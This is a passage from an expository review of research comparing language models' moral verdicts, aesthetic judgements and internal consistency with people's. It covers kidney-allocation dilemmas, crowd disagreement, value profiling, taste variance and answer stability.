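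Dickerson and colleagues answered that question better by repeating the first experiment with a third option, to flip a coin. Each coin flip is one decider's answer to one case, so it cannot result from disagreement between people who are each sure of their choice. People chose it fairly evenly across the cases. The models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the others. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. Some people may have flipped the coin out of fairness rather than doubt, since it gives both patients an equal chance, but the models rarely flipped it for either reason.

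### What light training changed

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on people's decisions. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The data came from 132 people who had each decided 40 cases. They trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten.

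Qwen-3-14B improved most. Its accuracy in predicting a person's choice between two patients rose from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent, and from 45.2 to 65.8 per cent when a coin flip was also possible. A decision tree, a set of simple branching rules fitted to the same examples, reached 77.6 and 64.4 per cent. So a few thousand examples brought the language model about level with a method that learned from those examples alone. None of these methods could be right every time, because the input described the patients but not the person deciding. If 60 of 100 people choose the first patient in a given pair, the best possible prediction is wrong for the other 40.

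Before training, none of the four models ever flipped the coin. Afterwards they flipped it often, but usually not when people did. In more than 60 per cent of the decisions where the models flipped, the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of people's flips. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate, but these figures alone don't establish that. If a quarter of people flipped the coin in every case, a model that flipped at random a quarter of the time would have the right rate of indecision in every case. Yet the person would have chosen a patient in three-quarters of the decisions where the model flipped, and the model would miss three-quarters of people's flips. A better test would compare the share of people who flip in each case with the model's probability of flipping.

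### Everyday conflicts and divided verdicts

The Moral Dilemma Dataset allows that kind of comparison for everyday conflicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* builds it from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, a parent of two asks whether it is acceptable not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each one as a neutral account, because models may have seen the forum in training and may side with whoever is telling the story. They kept only the 7.2 per cent that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as forum posts in three attempts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, each with a written reason.

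Ten models judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The GPT models came closest to people, with an average difference of 0.25 in the share of verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable. The Claude models averaged 0.28. Giving the models an age and gender typical of the forum's users did not improve on the best of these results. Collecting the verdicts from several models instead of one, a method the paper calls a council, reduced the difference to 0.22.

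The differences between models and people were small when at least nine in ten people agreed and grew as people became more divided. Much of this pattern would arise if models simply gave the same verdict nearly every time. A model that always sided with the majority would differ from people by 0.05 when 95 per cent of them agreed and by 0.40 when 60 per cent agreed. When people split evenly, neither verdict has a majority, so the whole difference comes from the model favouring one verdict too heavily. In those cases the GPT models differed from people by about 0.34 on average, as would a model that gave the same verdict 84 times in 100. This is the clearest evidence that models reproduce too little of people's disagreement. The human judgments came from users of one English-language forum, who are unlikely to represent people in general.

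The models' written reasons were also less varied than people's. The researchers used a language model to identify the values in each reason, and sorted them into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions and only 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Some of the difference must come from comparing thousands of forum users with ten models, since each user probably also relies on a few favourite values.

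### Dynamic Moral Profiling

If models are too uniform because they appeal to too few values, supplying a wider range should bring their verdicts closer to people's. The paper's method for this, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human reasons. These shares form the overall distribution, G₀.
2. For each topic, such as family or work, fit a distribution Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. The number α sets how closely each topic follows the overall shares, and the researchers chose 10, which allows moderate departures.
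3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles from its topic's distribution as there are human verdicts. One profile might give autonomy a weight of 0.5, child welfare 0.3 and honesty 0.2.
4. Give the model one profile per call and ask it to judge the dilemma in the light of those values.

The profiles contain no verdicts, so a model could keep its original answer and justify it in new terms. In practice, the average difference from people fell from the council's 22 percentage points to 8. The 64.3 per cent improvement reported in the paper is the proportional reduction in this difference. On the most divided dilemmas, the difference fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent.

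The researchers had taken the values from people's comments on the same dilemmas, so they also tested the method on 300 new dilemmas. The difference fell from 24 points to 11, a 54.2 per cent improvement. This gain was smaller than on the original dilemmas but still large, at least within the same forum.

The researchers also built profiles from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six broad kinds, such as care, fairness and loyalty, but these brought no improvement. The specific values therefore seem to matter, although any instruction that makes answers vary could reduce the difference where people are evenly split, and the broad profiles may have varied the verdicts less. The method may increase the difference where people mostly agree. The difference is 8 points overall and 5 on the most divided dilemmas, so it must average more than 8 on the rest, perhaps because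 the profiles introduce disagreement that people don't have.

If a model's answers match a crowd's only over many calls, that does not help someone who asks once and sees one answer. The researchers therefore combined several profiles into a single reply that covers a range of reasonable views. The 100 people who compared these combined replies with ordinary ones found the combined replies clearly more pluralistic but preferred them only 51.6 per cent of the time.

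### How models differ from one another

The council came closer to people than any single model partly because models do not all give the same verdicts. Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench (2026) compares models on 100 everyday scenarios. In one, a head of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass the rules to enrol a child in a cancer trial. Three models judge by majority vote whether each response is more deontological (putting duties first) or more consequentialist (putting outcomes first).

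The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that recent Claude models were the most deontological. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24 per cent of the requests that would have broken a duty, and was especially unwilling to be dishonest. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist and did things that other models refused to do. OpenAI's GPT-5 models relied heavily on what the user wanted and mostly avoided moral language. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when it was instructed to reason as a deontologist or a consequentialist.

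The scenarios are phrased as requests, so the results reflect both moral preference and obedience. Grok may do what a user asks without weighing the outcomes. The three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, belong to model families being tested. The Decoder reports no human answers for comparison, so the benchmark cannot show which model is closest to people. Even so, the results show that in 2026 a user's choice of provider could still decide whether a model would reveal something told in confidence.

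### Predicting one person's choices

A model that reproduces neither people's doubt nor their variety may still predict individuals' choices if it is given enough information about them. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, tested this with 1,991 Chilean adults who had each made 20 choices between two policy proposals. These choices are political rather than moral, but they also have no agreed answer. The researchers gave nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families a description of each person, including the person's own position on a left-right scale, and asked the models to predict that person's choice.

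Across three temperature settings, the models picked the person's actual choice between 51.0 and 57.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. People's choices were partly predictable, since a Bradley-Terry ranking of the proposals by popularity was right 67.9 per cent of the time on each person's last two choices. The language models were right between 53.0 and 61.4 per cent of the time on the same choices. The ranking had the advantage of being fitted to these Chileans' earlier choices, but it ignored all differences between people. It still did better, so the models not only lacked variety but also misjudged which proposals Chileans generally liked.

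The simulated people also varied far less than real people. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed both groups on a two-dimensional map, with people who made similar choices close together. The variance of the simulated people's positions was between 0.4 and 6.2 per cent of the real people's. The simulated people's choices followed politics more closely than real people's did. A classifier that used choices and backgrounds predicted whether people placed themselves on the left or the right with 67.4 per cent accuracy for real people and 92.5 per cent for those simulated by Qwen3-32B. Leaving the left-right position out of the description improved the match with real people's choices in all six comparisons.

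Part of the problem lay in the prompt, which gave political position as a bare number. When the researchers labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right", Qwen3-32B's division of proposals between left and right, which had been roughly the reverse of the real one, matched it moderately well. But its agreement with individuals rose by only 4.2 points, and the simulated Chileans became even more alike. Agreement was higher in France (65.1 to 68.7 per cent) and Brazil (57.2 to 63.6 per cent), but the countries cannot be ranked because the proposals differed. The simulated people were much too similar in those countries as well. All the models were open and of modest size, and the largest models of 2026 might do better.

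### Does the forced choice create the gap?

Most of these studies require a choice between two options. A careful decider might want neither, so a model's firm choices could result from the question format rather than from firm preferences. GPT-4o's answers about lives in different countries support this explanation, since it chose "No preference" every time Khan and colleagues allowed it. The kidney study is evidence against it, because the models could choose to flip a coin but rarely did. Perhaps developers train models to treat nationalities equally but give them no such rule about drinkers and parents.

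But a coin flip leaves the outcome to chance, and people in a dilemma often look for a better option. The pharmacist could release a single dose to last until a doctor can sign in the morning, a compromise that partly serves both aims. Or the pharmacist could ask the hospital to let a senior nurse approve urgent releases at night, which reframes the problem as a fault in the rule.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added one compromise and one reframed option to each of 307 dilemmas, a collection they call MoralAltDataset. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. About half the dilemmas come from film plots and ask for advice, and the rest involve situations that an AI system might face. Five people judged each dilemma, and the majority's choice counted as the human choice. Fifteen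 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same dilemmas.

| Who wrote the added options | People chose one | Models chose one (average of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.2% | 82.0% |

People and models very often chose an added option over the original two, mostly the compromise. The objection is therefore partly right, because a forced choice hides a shared preference for middle courses. In the film-based dilemmas about safety, though, both rarely chose an added option. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions stressed feasibility and resolving the conflict, which may have made compromise more attractive.

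Across all 307 dilemmas, people chose an added option about 61 per cent of the time and models about 60 per cent. These averages match only because the models chose human-written options less often than people did and GPT-5's options more often. Every group of models, not just GPT-5 itself, chose GPT-5's options at least 40 percentage points more often than the human-written ones. People chose GPT-5's options only slightly more often, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas and these may have been better suited to a third option. GPT-5's options may also be better, since evaluators preferred its compromises to human-written ones in side-by-side comparisons. But that quality hardly affected what people chose, so it is more likely that the models were responding to a style of writing they share with GPT-5.

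Choi and colleagues also report that when most people chose an added option, the models did too in 69 per cent of the advice dilemmas and 65 per cent of the others. When most people chose one of the original two options, the models did so only half the time. But models that chose added options at random 60 per cent of the time would score 60 per cent on the first measure and 40 per cent on the second. The real models beat those figures by 5 to 10 points. Offering a compromise therefore brings the models' overall rate of choosing one close to people's, but the models are only slightly better than chance at choosing it in the same dilemmas as people do.

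## Aesthetic preferences: shared taste and personal taste

Researchers who study beauty often ask people to rate the same things twice, which lets them divide the ratings into three parts. Shared taste is the part that people have in common, personal taste is the stable part that is peculiar to each person, and noise is the part that changes when the same person rates the same thing again. The moral studies mostly asked each person about a case only once, and a single round of answers cannot show whether two people who disagree would still disagree a week later.

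### Why people must rate twice

Suppose Anna and Ben rate four pictures from 1 to 7, and do so again a week later.

| Picture | Anna, week 1 | Anna, week 2 | Ben, week 1 | Ben, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract canvas | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Landscape | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Portrait | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Still life | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the first week Ben rates the still life three points higher than Anna. They may have different tastes, or Ben may have been in a generous mood. In the second week the gap shrinks to one point, so some of the original gap was probably noise. But in both weeks Anna prefers the abstract canvas to the landscape and Ben prefers the landscape, which looks like a real difference in taste.

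Covariance measures how much two sets of ratings rise and fall together. To calculate it, one subtracts each set's average from the ratings in that set, multiplies the two differences for each picture, adds up the products and divides by the number of pictures minus one.

1. Pair each of Anna's weeks with each of Ben's. The four covariances are 4, 8, 0 and 4, and their average is 4. This is the variance due to shared taste, because personal taste and noise do not systematically make two people's ratings rise and fall together.
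2. Pair each person's first week with their second. Both covariances are 6. Shared and personal taste both last from one week to the next, so personal taste accounts for 6 − 4 = 2.
3. Calculate the variance of the ratings in each of the four columns. The average is 7.33, so noise accounts for 7.33 − 6 = 1.33.

With only the first week's data, the covariance would still be 4 and the average variance 7.33, but we could not tell how much of the remaining 3.33 was personal taste and how much was noise.

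Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, defines a beholder index, the personal part of the variance that is stable over time:

beholder index = personal / (personal + shared)

For Anna and Ben, the index is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33, though two people and four pictures are far too few for a reliable estimate. Anna and Ben have the same average rating. If Ben had rated every picture a point lower, it could mean that he likes pictures less than Anna does or just that he uses the scale differently. Hönekopp therefore calculates a second index that counts such differences as personal taste. In one of his experiments, people who gave lower ratings also tended to look at the faces for less time, so he concludes that differences in average ratings at least partly reflect how much people like the faces.

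### Faces, landscapes and paintings

Personal taste mattered about as much as shared taste in three experiments by Hönekopp on facial attractiveness. In the first, 31 people rated 77 faces twice, a week apart. Shared taste accounted for 34 per cent of the variance, personal taste for 33 per cent and noise for 18 per cent. Most of the rest came from differences in people's average ratings. The beholder index, which is personal taste's share of the variance due to taste, was 0.49, or 0.57 if those differences count as personal taste. It was 0.56 or 0.65 in the second experiment, with Asian, Black and white faces and judges, and 0.44 or 0.57 in the third, with 100 students.

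Many earlier researchers concluded from Cronbach's alpha that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. Alpha estimates how closely the average ratings of one group would match those of another group of the same size. With enough people, the averages match well even if individuals hardly agree. Hönekopp calculates that 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 would produce an alpha of 0.90. In his first experiment, alpha was 0.95, but two people's ratings correlated at about 0.40.

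The index also depends on which faces people see, so no single figure describes how personal taste in faces is. It rose to 0.84 when Hönekopp kept only the faces with middling average ratings and fell to 0.35 with only the most and least attractive faces. The variance due to personal taste was nearly the same in both sets, but the variance due to shared taste was about ten times as large in the second.

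Personal standards also affect social judgements. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant an unfamiliar face looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but at 0.37 with other people's. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so nearly all the stable variance was shared between raters.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to abstract paintings as well as faces. They chose both sets to vary widely in appeal, which makes the comparison fairer. All 95 participants were women, and all the faces were men's. One group rated the pictures by their own taste, with these results:

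| | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste (share of variance) | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Personal taste (share of variance) | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Noise (share of variance) | 18.2% | 22.6% |
| Beholder index | 0.36 | 0.74 |

Noise was only slightly greater for the paintings than for the faces, so people disagreed about the paintings mainly because they had different, fairly stable tastes. A second group predicted how other people would rate the pictures. Their average predictions correlated with the first group's average ratings at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings. People apparently know others' taste in faces much better than their taste in abstract paintings.

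Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared faces, landscapes, architecture and art. People rated the images and pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports agreement between observers of 66 per cent for faces, 29 per cent for landscapes, 12 per cent for architecture and 8 per cent for art. People were about equally consistent with themselves in all four domains, so noise does not explain the differences.

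*Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) reports the researchers' suggestion that people come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgements of these are more likely to affect everyday decisions. Architecture doesn't fit this explanation well, since people live and work in buildings but agree about architecture hardly more than about art. Shared experience could also produce agreement. Chamberlain cites a study in which adults and four-year-olds both paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them.

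Personal taste depends partly on what a picture means to the viewer. The Association for Psychological Science's *In the “I” of the Beholder* describes a later study in which an artwork's relevance to the viewer's own life accounted for 28 per cent of the variance in its appeal.

People may differ in how much they care about a feature or in whether they like or dislike it. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested which of these better predicts people's ratings, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, people mostly valued the same features but gave them different weights. For artworks, preferences ranged continuously from favouring abstract works to favouring figurative ones. The average rating would be a poor guide to the tastes of the 28 per cent of the 553 raters who leaned the opposite way from the average. That share was much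 smaller when other people judged the same artworks, so it describes those raters and not art in general. Low agreement also does not always mean opposite tastes, because people agreed least about jokes, yet allowing for opposite preferences barely improved the predictions for them.

### What agreement with the average hides

A model that learned shared taste perfectly would match the average rating of a very large crowd. Its correlation with one person's ratings would be much lower:

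correlation with one person = √(shared / (shared + personal + noise))

By Leder and colleagues' figures, a model that perfectly captured shared taste would correlate at 0.71 with one person's ratings of faces, but at only 0.43 with their ratings of abstract paintings. If it also perfectly captured that person's own taste, the correlation for the paintings would rise to about 0.86, and noise in the ratings would keep it from going higher. Two people's ratings of these paintings correlate at only about 0.2, so the model of shared taste would predict a person's ratings better than another person's ratings would.

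Real models also predict average ratings better than one person's ratings. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), deep-learning models predicted the average ratings of five people with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67. When the models were trained and tested on one person's ratings, the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.40.

Repeated calls to a language model differ only by chance, so they would show almost no personal taste in Hönekopp's analysis. The model could still describe many tastes if prompted, but the researcher would have to specify them. Age and sex may be poor substitutes for taste. Higashi's method could summarise what a person likes from a few ratings, but the summaries did not encode the demographic details those people reported.

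The same problem arises when a model judges writing. Tang and colleagues imagine two readers, one who wants a fast plot and a clear resolution and another who wants introspection and an ambiguous ending. A model could score the story separately for each reader if it knew their tastes, or it could explain who would enjoy the story and why.

### Photographs, emotions and the body

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compares how people and models judged the beauty of photographs and what feelings they reported with it. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 511 Japanese speakers each saw 18 of 347 photographs, and at least 12 people judged each photograph. Participants clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt sensations. They also rated beauty, valence (how pleasant the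 feeling was) and arousal (how stirred up they felt) from 1 to 9, and chose from a list of 32 emotions the three they felt most strongly.

The researchers showed the same photographs, one at a time, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, leading models of mid-2025. They prompted the models in Japanese and English, once at a temperature of 0 and five times at 0.7. The models used the same scales for beauty, valence and arousal. For emotions, they either chose the top three or rated all 32. They used whole numbers to rate how strongly each photograph was associated with the head, the upper and lower abdomen, and each hand and foot, instead of clicking on an image of a body.

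The models' average beauty ratings rose almost point for point with people's (a line fitted to the averages had a slope of 0.97), although the slope does not measure how closely individual photographs followed the line. The models also rated the photographs about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than people did. Even so, the models' average was typically closer to one person's rating than another person's rating was. This does not show that the models' ratings reflected individual tastes, since an average usually predicts a person's rating better than a randomly chosen stranger's rating does. The human average was closer still, though it had a slight advantage because it included that person's own rating.

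People and models also appeared to respond to similar features of the photographs. The best predictors of both sets of beauty ratings were earlier viewers' liking for a photograph's content and their willingness to share it. Composition, light and colour were weaker predictors. But liking the content is almost a judgement of beauty, so these results are limited evidence of which features influenced either group.

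Most emotions were related to beauty in similar ways for people and models. Both associated beauty with admiration, joy and satisfaction, and less beautiful photographs with disgust, anxiety and disappointment. Awe and entrancement had no significant correlation with beauty in people but a strong positive one in every model. People found surprising photographs less beautiful, whereas the models either found them more beautiful or showed no such relationship.

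When the models had to name three emotions, they also chose from a narrower range than people did. But people made at least 36 choices for each photograph, while a model made three in a single call or 15 in five calls. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the result. They also point out that moving from one call to five mostly added emotions that were already common.

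People and models differed most in the bodily sensations they reported. In people, beauty correlated with a larger share of sensations in the upper abdomen, and arousal with a larger share in the lower abdomen. Neither correlated significantly with any other body part. In most of the models' results, beauty did not correlate positively with the upper abdomen, and it correlated negatively with the hands and feet. Arousal often correlated positively with sensations across much of the body. The models also differed from one another. In Gemini's answers, for example, beauty correlated negatively with every part except the head.

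### Does the lack of a body explain the difference?

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to interoception, the sensing of one's own bodily state, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. Their argument has three steps:

1. People's sense of beauty and arousal is connected with sensations inside the body.
2. Several people can see the same landscape and compare their descriptions, but nobody else can observe a person's inner sensations. People also perceive these sensations imprecisely and describe them differently.
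3. Text therefore conveys much about the outside world but little about inner sensations, so a model trained on text cannot reproduce how these relate to beauty.

They call the missing knowledge an "interoceptive world model". The argument is plausible, but the data show only that the answers differed. The study did not vary how much a model could have learned about bodily sensations, so it cannot show that missing knowledge caused the difference.

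The wording of the question is a simpler possible cause. People reported where they felt something, while the models reported which body parts they associated with the image. A model might name the feet because the photograph shows a dancer, so its answer need not describe sensations in its own feet. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the reporting methods, which they call slight, may have affected the results.

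The correlations are also hard to interpret because the researchers converted each set of answers into shares across the seven body parts. If the head's share rises, the combined share of the other parts must fall. A negative correlation between beauty and the hands or feet may therefore mean only that the model named the head or abdomen more often for beautiful photographs, even if its associations with the hands and feet were no weaker.

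Abe and colleagues also suggest a different cause, the training that shapes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's published principles for Claude favour responses that don't imply the model has a body. A model trained this way might be able to describe where in the body people feel beauty but not report such feelings as its own. Anthropic's principles cannot by themselves explain the results for GPT-4o and Gemini, although the developers of those models may have used similar rules.

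Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the models to predict where Japanese viewers would click. If the predictions were accurate, the models would have the knowledge that they lack according to the interoceptive account. Researchers could also ask people for the same seven numbers as the models, to see how much of the difference between people and models comes from asking them different questions.

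Evidence from a newer model is mixed. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compares Gemini-3-Flash's predictions of the emotions images evoke with people's ratings. Disagreement among people limits how well any model can predict their ratings. The model reached at least 98 per cent of that limit for valence, joy, sadness and disgust, but only 56 to 68 per cent for arousal. Its weakness on arousal fits the interoceptive explanation, since arousal is partly a bodily state. But disgust often has a strong bodily side too, and the model predicted it well.

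The models' average beauty ratings still followed people's, whatever explains the bodily reports. A model may therefore be able to predict which photographs most people will find beautiful without having learned where in the body people feel that beauty.

### Fitting a model to one person

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* concludes that predicting one person's taste was not feasible with about 140 training examples per person, and suggests that it may take orders of magnitude more. Higashi had more success with a method that first learned from many other people how tastes vary, then used a new person's ratings to estimate where that person fitted among them. For faces, 20 ratings raised the correlation with the person's remaining ratings from 0.590 to 0.622. For artworks, the gain was about 0.09 with 20 ratings and 0.12 with 100. Personal ratings helped more with artworks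 because the average rating is a poorer guide to one person's taste there. These were specialised prediction models, so a chatbot given the same 20 ratings in a prompt might not do as well.

A few ratings could be more useful if the pictures are well chosen. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) proposes choosing pictures by how much the public disagrees about them and how far the user's rating departs from the public's. For example, Anna's rating of an abstract canvas that divides people reveals more about her taste than her high rating of a sunset that nearly everyone likes. The method also draws on ratings from groups of people with similar tastes.

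An interview can add what ratings leave out, such as a childhood memory that makes a person fond of harbours. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports a study in which 30 people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interviewed each person about their tastes and used the answers to describe features that might matter to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored how well each description fitted each photograph. A final prediction model combined these scores with the prediction of an image network already fitted to that person's ratings.

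On 45 photographs kept back for testing, the network alone had an average error of 0.561 points, and the full system 0.549. The average improvement was 2.3 per cent, and it was greatest for photographs that people had given the top rating. This small gain measures only the part of personalisation that came from the interview and the descriptions together, because the network alone already had the person's earlier ratings.

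The system also came closer to people's original ratings than their own second ratings did. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's preferences at a given moment better than that person's future self does. But this comparison favours the system. If each rating is a stable taste plus independent noise with variance v, the difference between two ratings has variance 2v. The difference between one rating and a perfect prediction of the taste has variance v. With normally distributed noise, the perfect prediction's average error would be about 71 per cent of the average gap between the two ratings. A system can therefore misjudge someone's taste somewhat and still come closer to their first rating than their second rating does.

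Other people made the largest errors, even though they had seen 255 of the person's ratings and a summary of the interview. Abe and colleagues think the predictors' own tastes probably influenced their predictions. Leder and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they asked women to rate abstract paintings as others would, the beholder index fell only from 0.74 to 0.68. The women may have been unable to set their own tastes aside, or they may have disagreed about what other people like.

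## Internal consistency

The simplest kind of internal consistency is giving the same answer when a question is repeated. Anna is consistent in this sense if she releases the drug every time she faces the case and picks the abstract canvas again in the spring. Ben lacks this consistency because he releases the drug on some nights and withholds it on others. People also often rate the same painting differently a week later.

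A second kind is transitivity, which concerns three or more options. If Anna picks the abstract over the landscape and the landscape over the portrait, she should pick the abstract over the portrait. A pharmacist who would rather give a full course of the drug than a single dose, and a single dose than nothing, should also give the full course rather than nothing.

A decider's choices should also agree with its stated principles. Ben is inconsistent if he says that health comes before any rule but withholds the drug, or says that craftsmanship matters most but picks the clumsier painting. Finally, a decider's decisions should agree with its ratings. If Ben rates the nerve damage 6 out of 7 for seriousness and breaking the rule only 2, we expect him to release the drug. Likewise, if he rates the landscape 6 and the abstract 4, we expect him to hang the landscape.

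Decisions seldom depend only on principles and ratings. Ben may think the landscape is the better painting and still hang the abstract because the wall is dark. A mismatch between a choice and a principle or rating is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than a circle of choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Determinism, correctness and confidence

At a temperature of 0, a model gives almost the same answer each time it is asked the same question, but its answers to different questions can still be inconsistent with each other. If its most probable answers are to prefer an abstract painting to a landscape, the landscape to a portrait, and the portrait to the abstract, repeated runs will produce the same cycle of preferences.

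*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports stable answers that make little sense together. It tests how models vote on a tax that pays for a watershed programme, given the income of the person they are advising. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the income was $75,000, so its answers put no limit on what the programme was worth. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued a whole region less than the local watershed inside it. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did not make this mistake, and at $3,000 they voted yes 0 and 8 per cent of the time.

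A decider can be consistent and still be wrong, as a pharmacist would be who withheld every drug from every patient. Consistency is also distinct from confidence. A model can be nearly certain of each choice and still choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that picks each of two equally good paintings half the time is uncertain, but its choice probabilities are coherent. High decisiveness guarantees that a decider will mostly repeat its choices, but not that those choices will be transitive.

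### How often people reverse a moral choice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. For each of these pairs, the researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers that favoured the patient they chose more often, so it could not fall below 50 per cent.

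In the larger of the two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. Average stability was at least 99 per cent for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent for the three that divided people. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

A stability of 86 per cent means that people departed from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time, but two answers from the same person differ more often than that. Ben's stability is 60 per cent, so his decisions on two random nights differ 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Allowing for the spread between people, two answers from the same person to one of the divisive kidney pairs would differ about a fifth of the time. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas in which 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their answer on whether someone should sacrifice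 a few people to save others. The kidney figure is close to the upper end of that range.

Many of the reversals seem to have occurred because the two patients had similar priority in the eyes of the person choosing. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and from these weights calculated a priority score for every patient. People's choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were close. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. The number of differences between the patients did not explain the reversals either. Choices could be 99 per cent stable even when the patients differed in all five features, if most of the differences favoured the same patient.

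Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their choices were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People who considered more features were less stable, and so were people who deliberated longer.

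These figures suggest that individual people reverse themselves more often than the models in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study, which left that comparison open. None of those models went against its own majority choice much more than 6 per cent of the time. But the two studies used different pairs of patients, and a higher temperature would have made the models less stable.

### Change of mind or noise?

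Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models' predictions agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew. The correlation was only −0.12, but it suggests that some people were changing how they decided, because reversals caused only by noise would be no more common after a week than after a day.

People whose answers were relatively stable came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, while the 153 people who were least stable on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. Prediction models trained on individual people's choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the most stable group. Keswani and colleagues point out that relying on fewer features could mean that people are tired or that their views have settled. It is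 impossible to tell which from choices alone, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

Fitted models can also exaggerate how much people change. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment, models fitted to different sessions of one person predicted the same choice for about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. The researchers also simulated a decision-maker that always applied the same five rules in the same order. Models fitted to its sessions matched on only 89 per cent of pairs, so roughly half of the apparent change in real people may have come from fitting a model to 60 choices. Models of two different people matched on 73 per cent of pairs, not much less than models of the same person.

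Aesthetic judgements appear to be at least as unstable. Leder and colleagues' division of the variance implies that a person's first and second ratings correlate at about 0.79 for faces and 0.73 for abstract paintings. Hönekopp's first experiment implies the same figure for faces. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, people would reverse their ranking of two randomly chosen faces about 21 per cent of the time, and of two abstract paintings about 24 per cent. These rates are slightly higher than the rate for the divisive kidney pairs, even though a random pair of pictures is often an easy choice. People might be more consistent if they chose between two pictures directly instead of rating each one separately.

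### How unreliable answers limit agreement

A model cannot agree perfectly with people who do not agree with themselves. Reliability is the correlation between two rounds of answers from the same decider. If the noise in people's answers is independent of the noise in the model's, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(people's reliability × model's reliability)

Suppose people's ratings have a reliability of 0.70 and the model's have a reliability of 0.95. Even if their underlying judgements match exactly, the maximum expected correlation between their ratings is √(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.82. An observed correlation of 0.75 is then about 92 per cent of the maximum. A perfectly repeatable model would raise the maximum only to 0.84, because most of the noise is in people's ratings.

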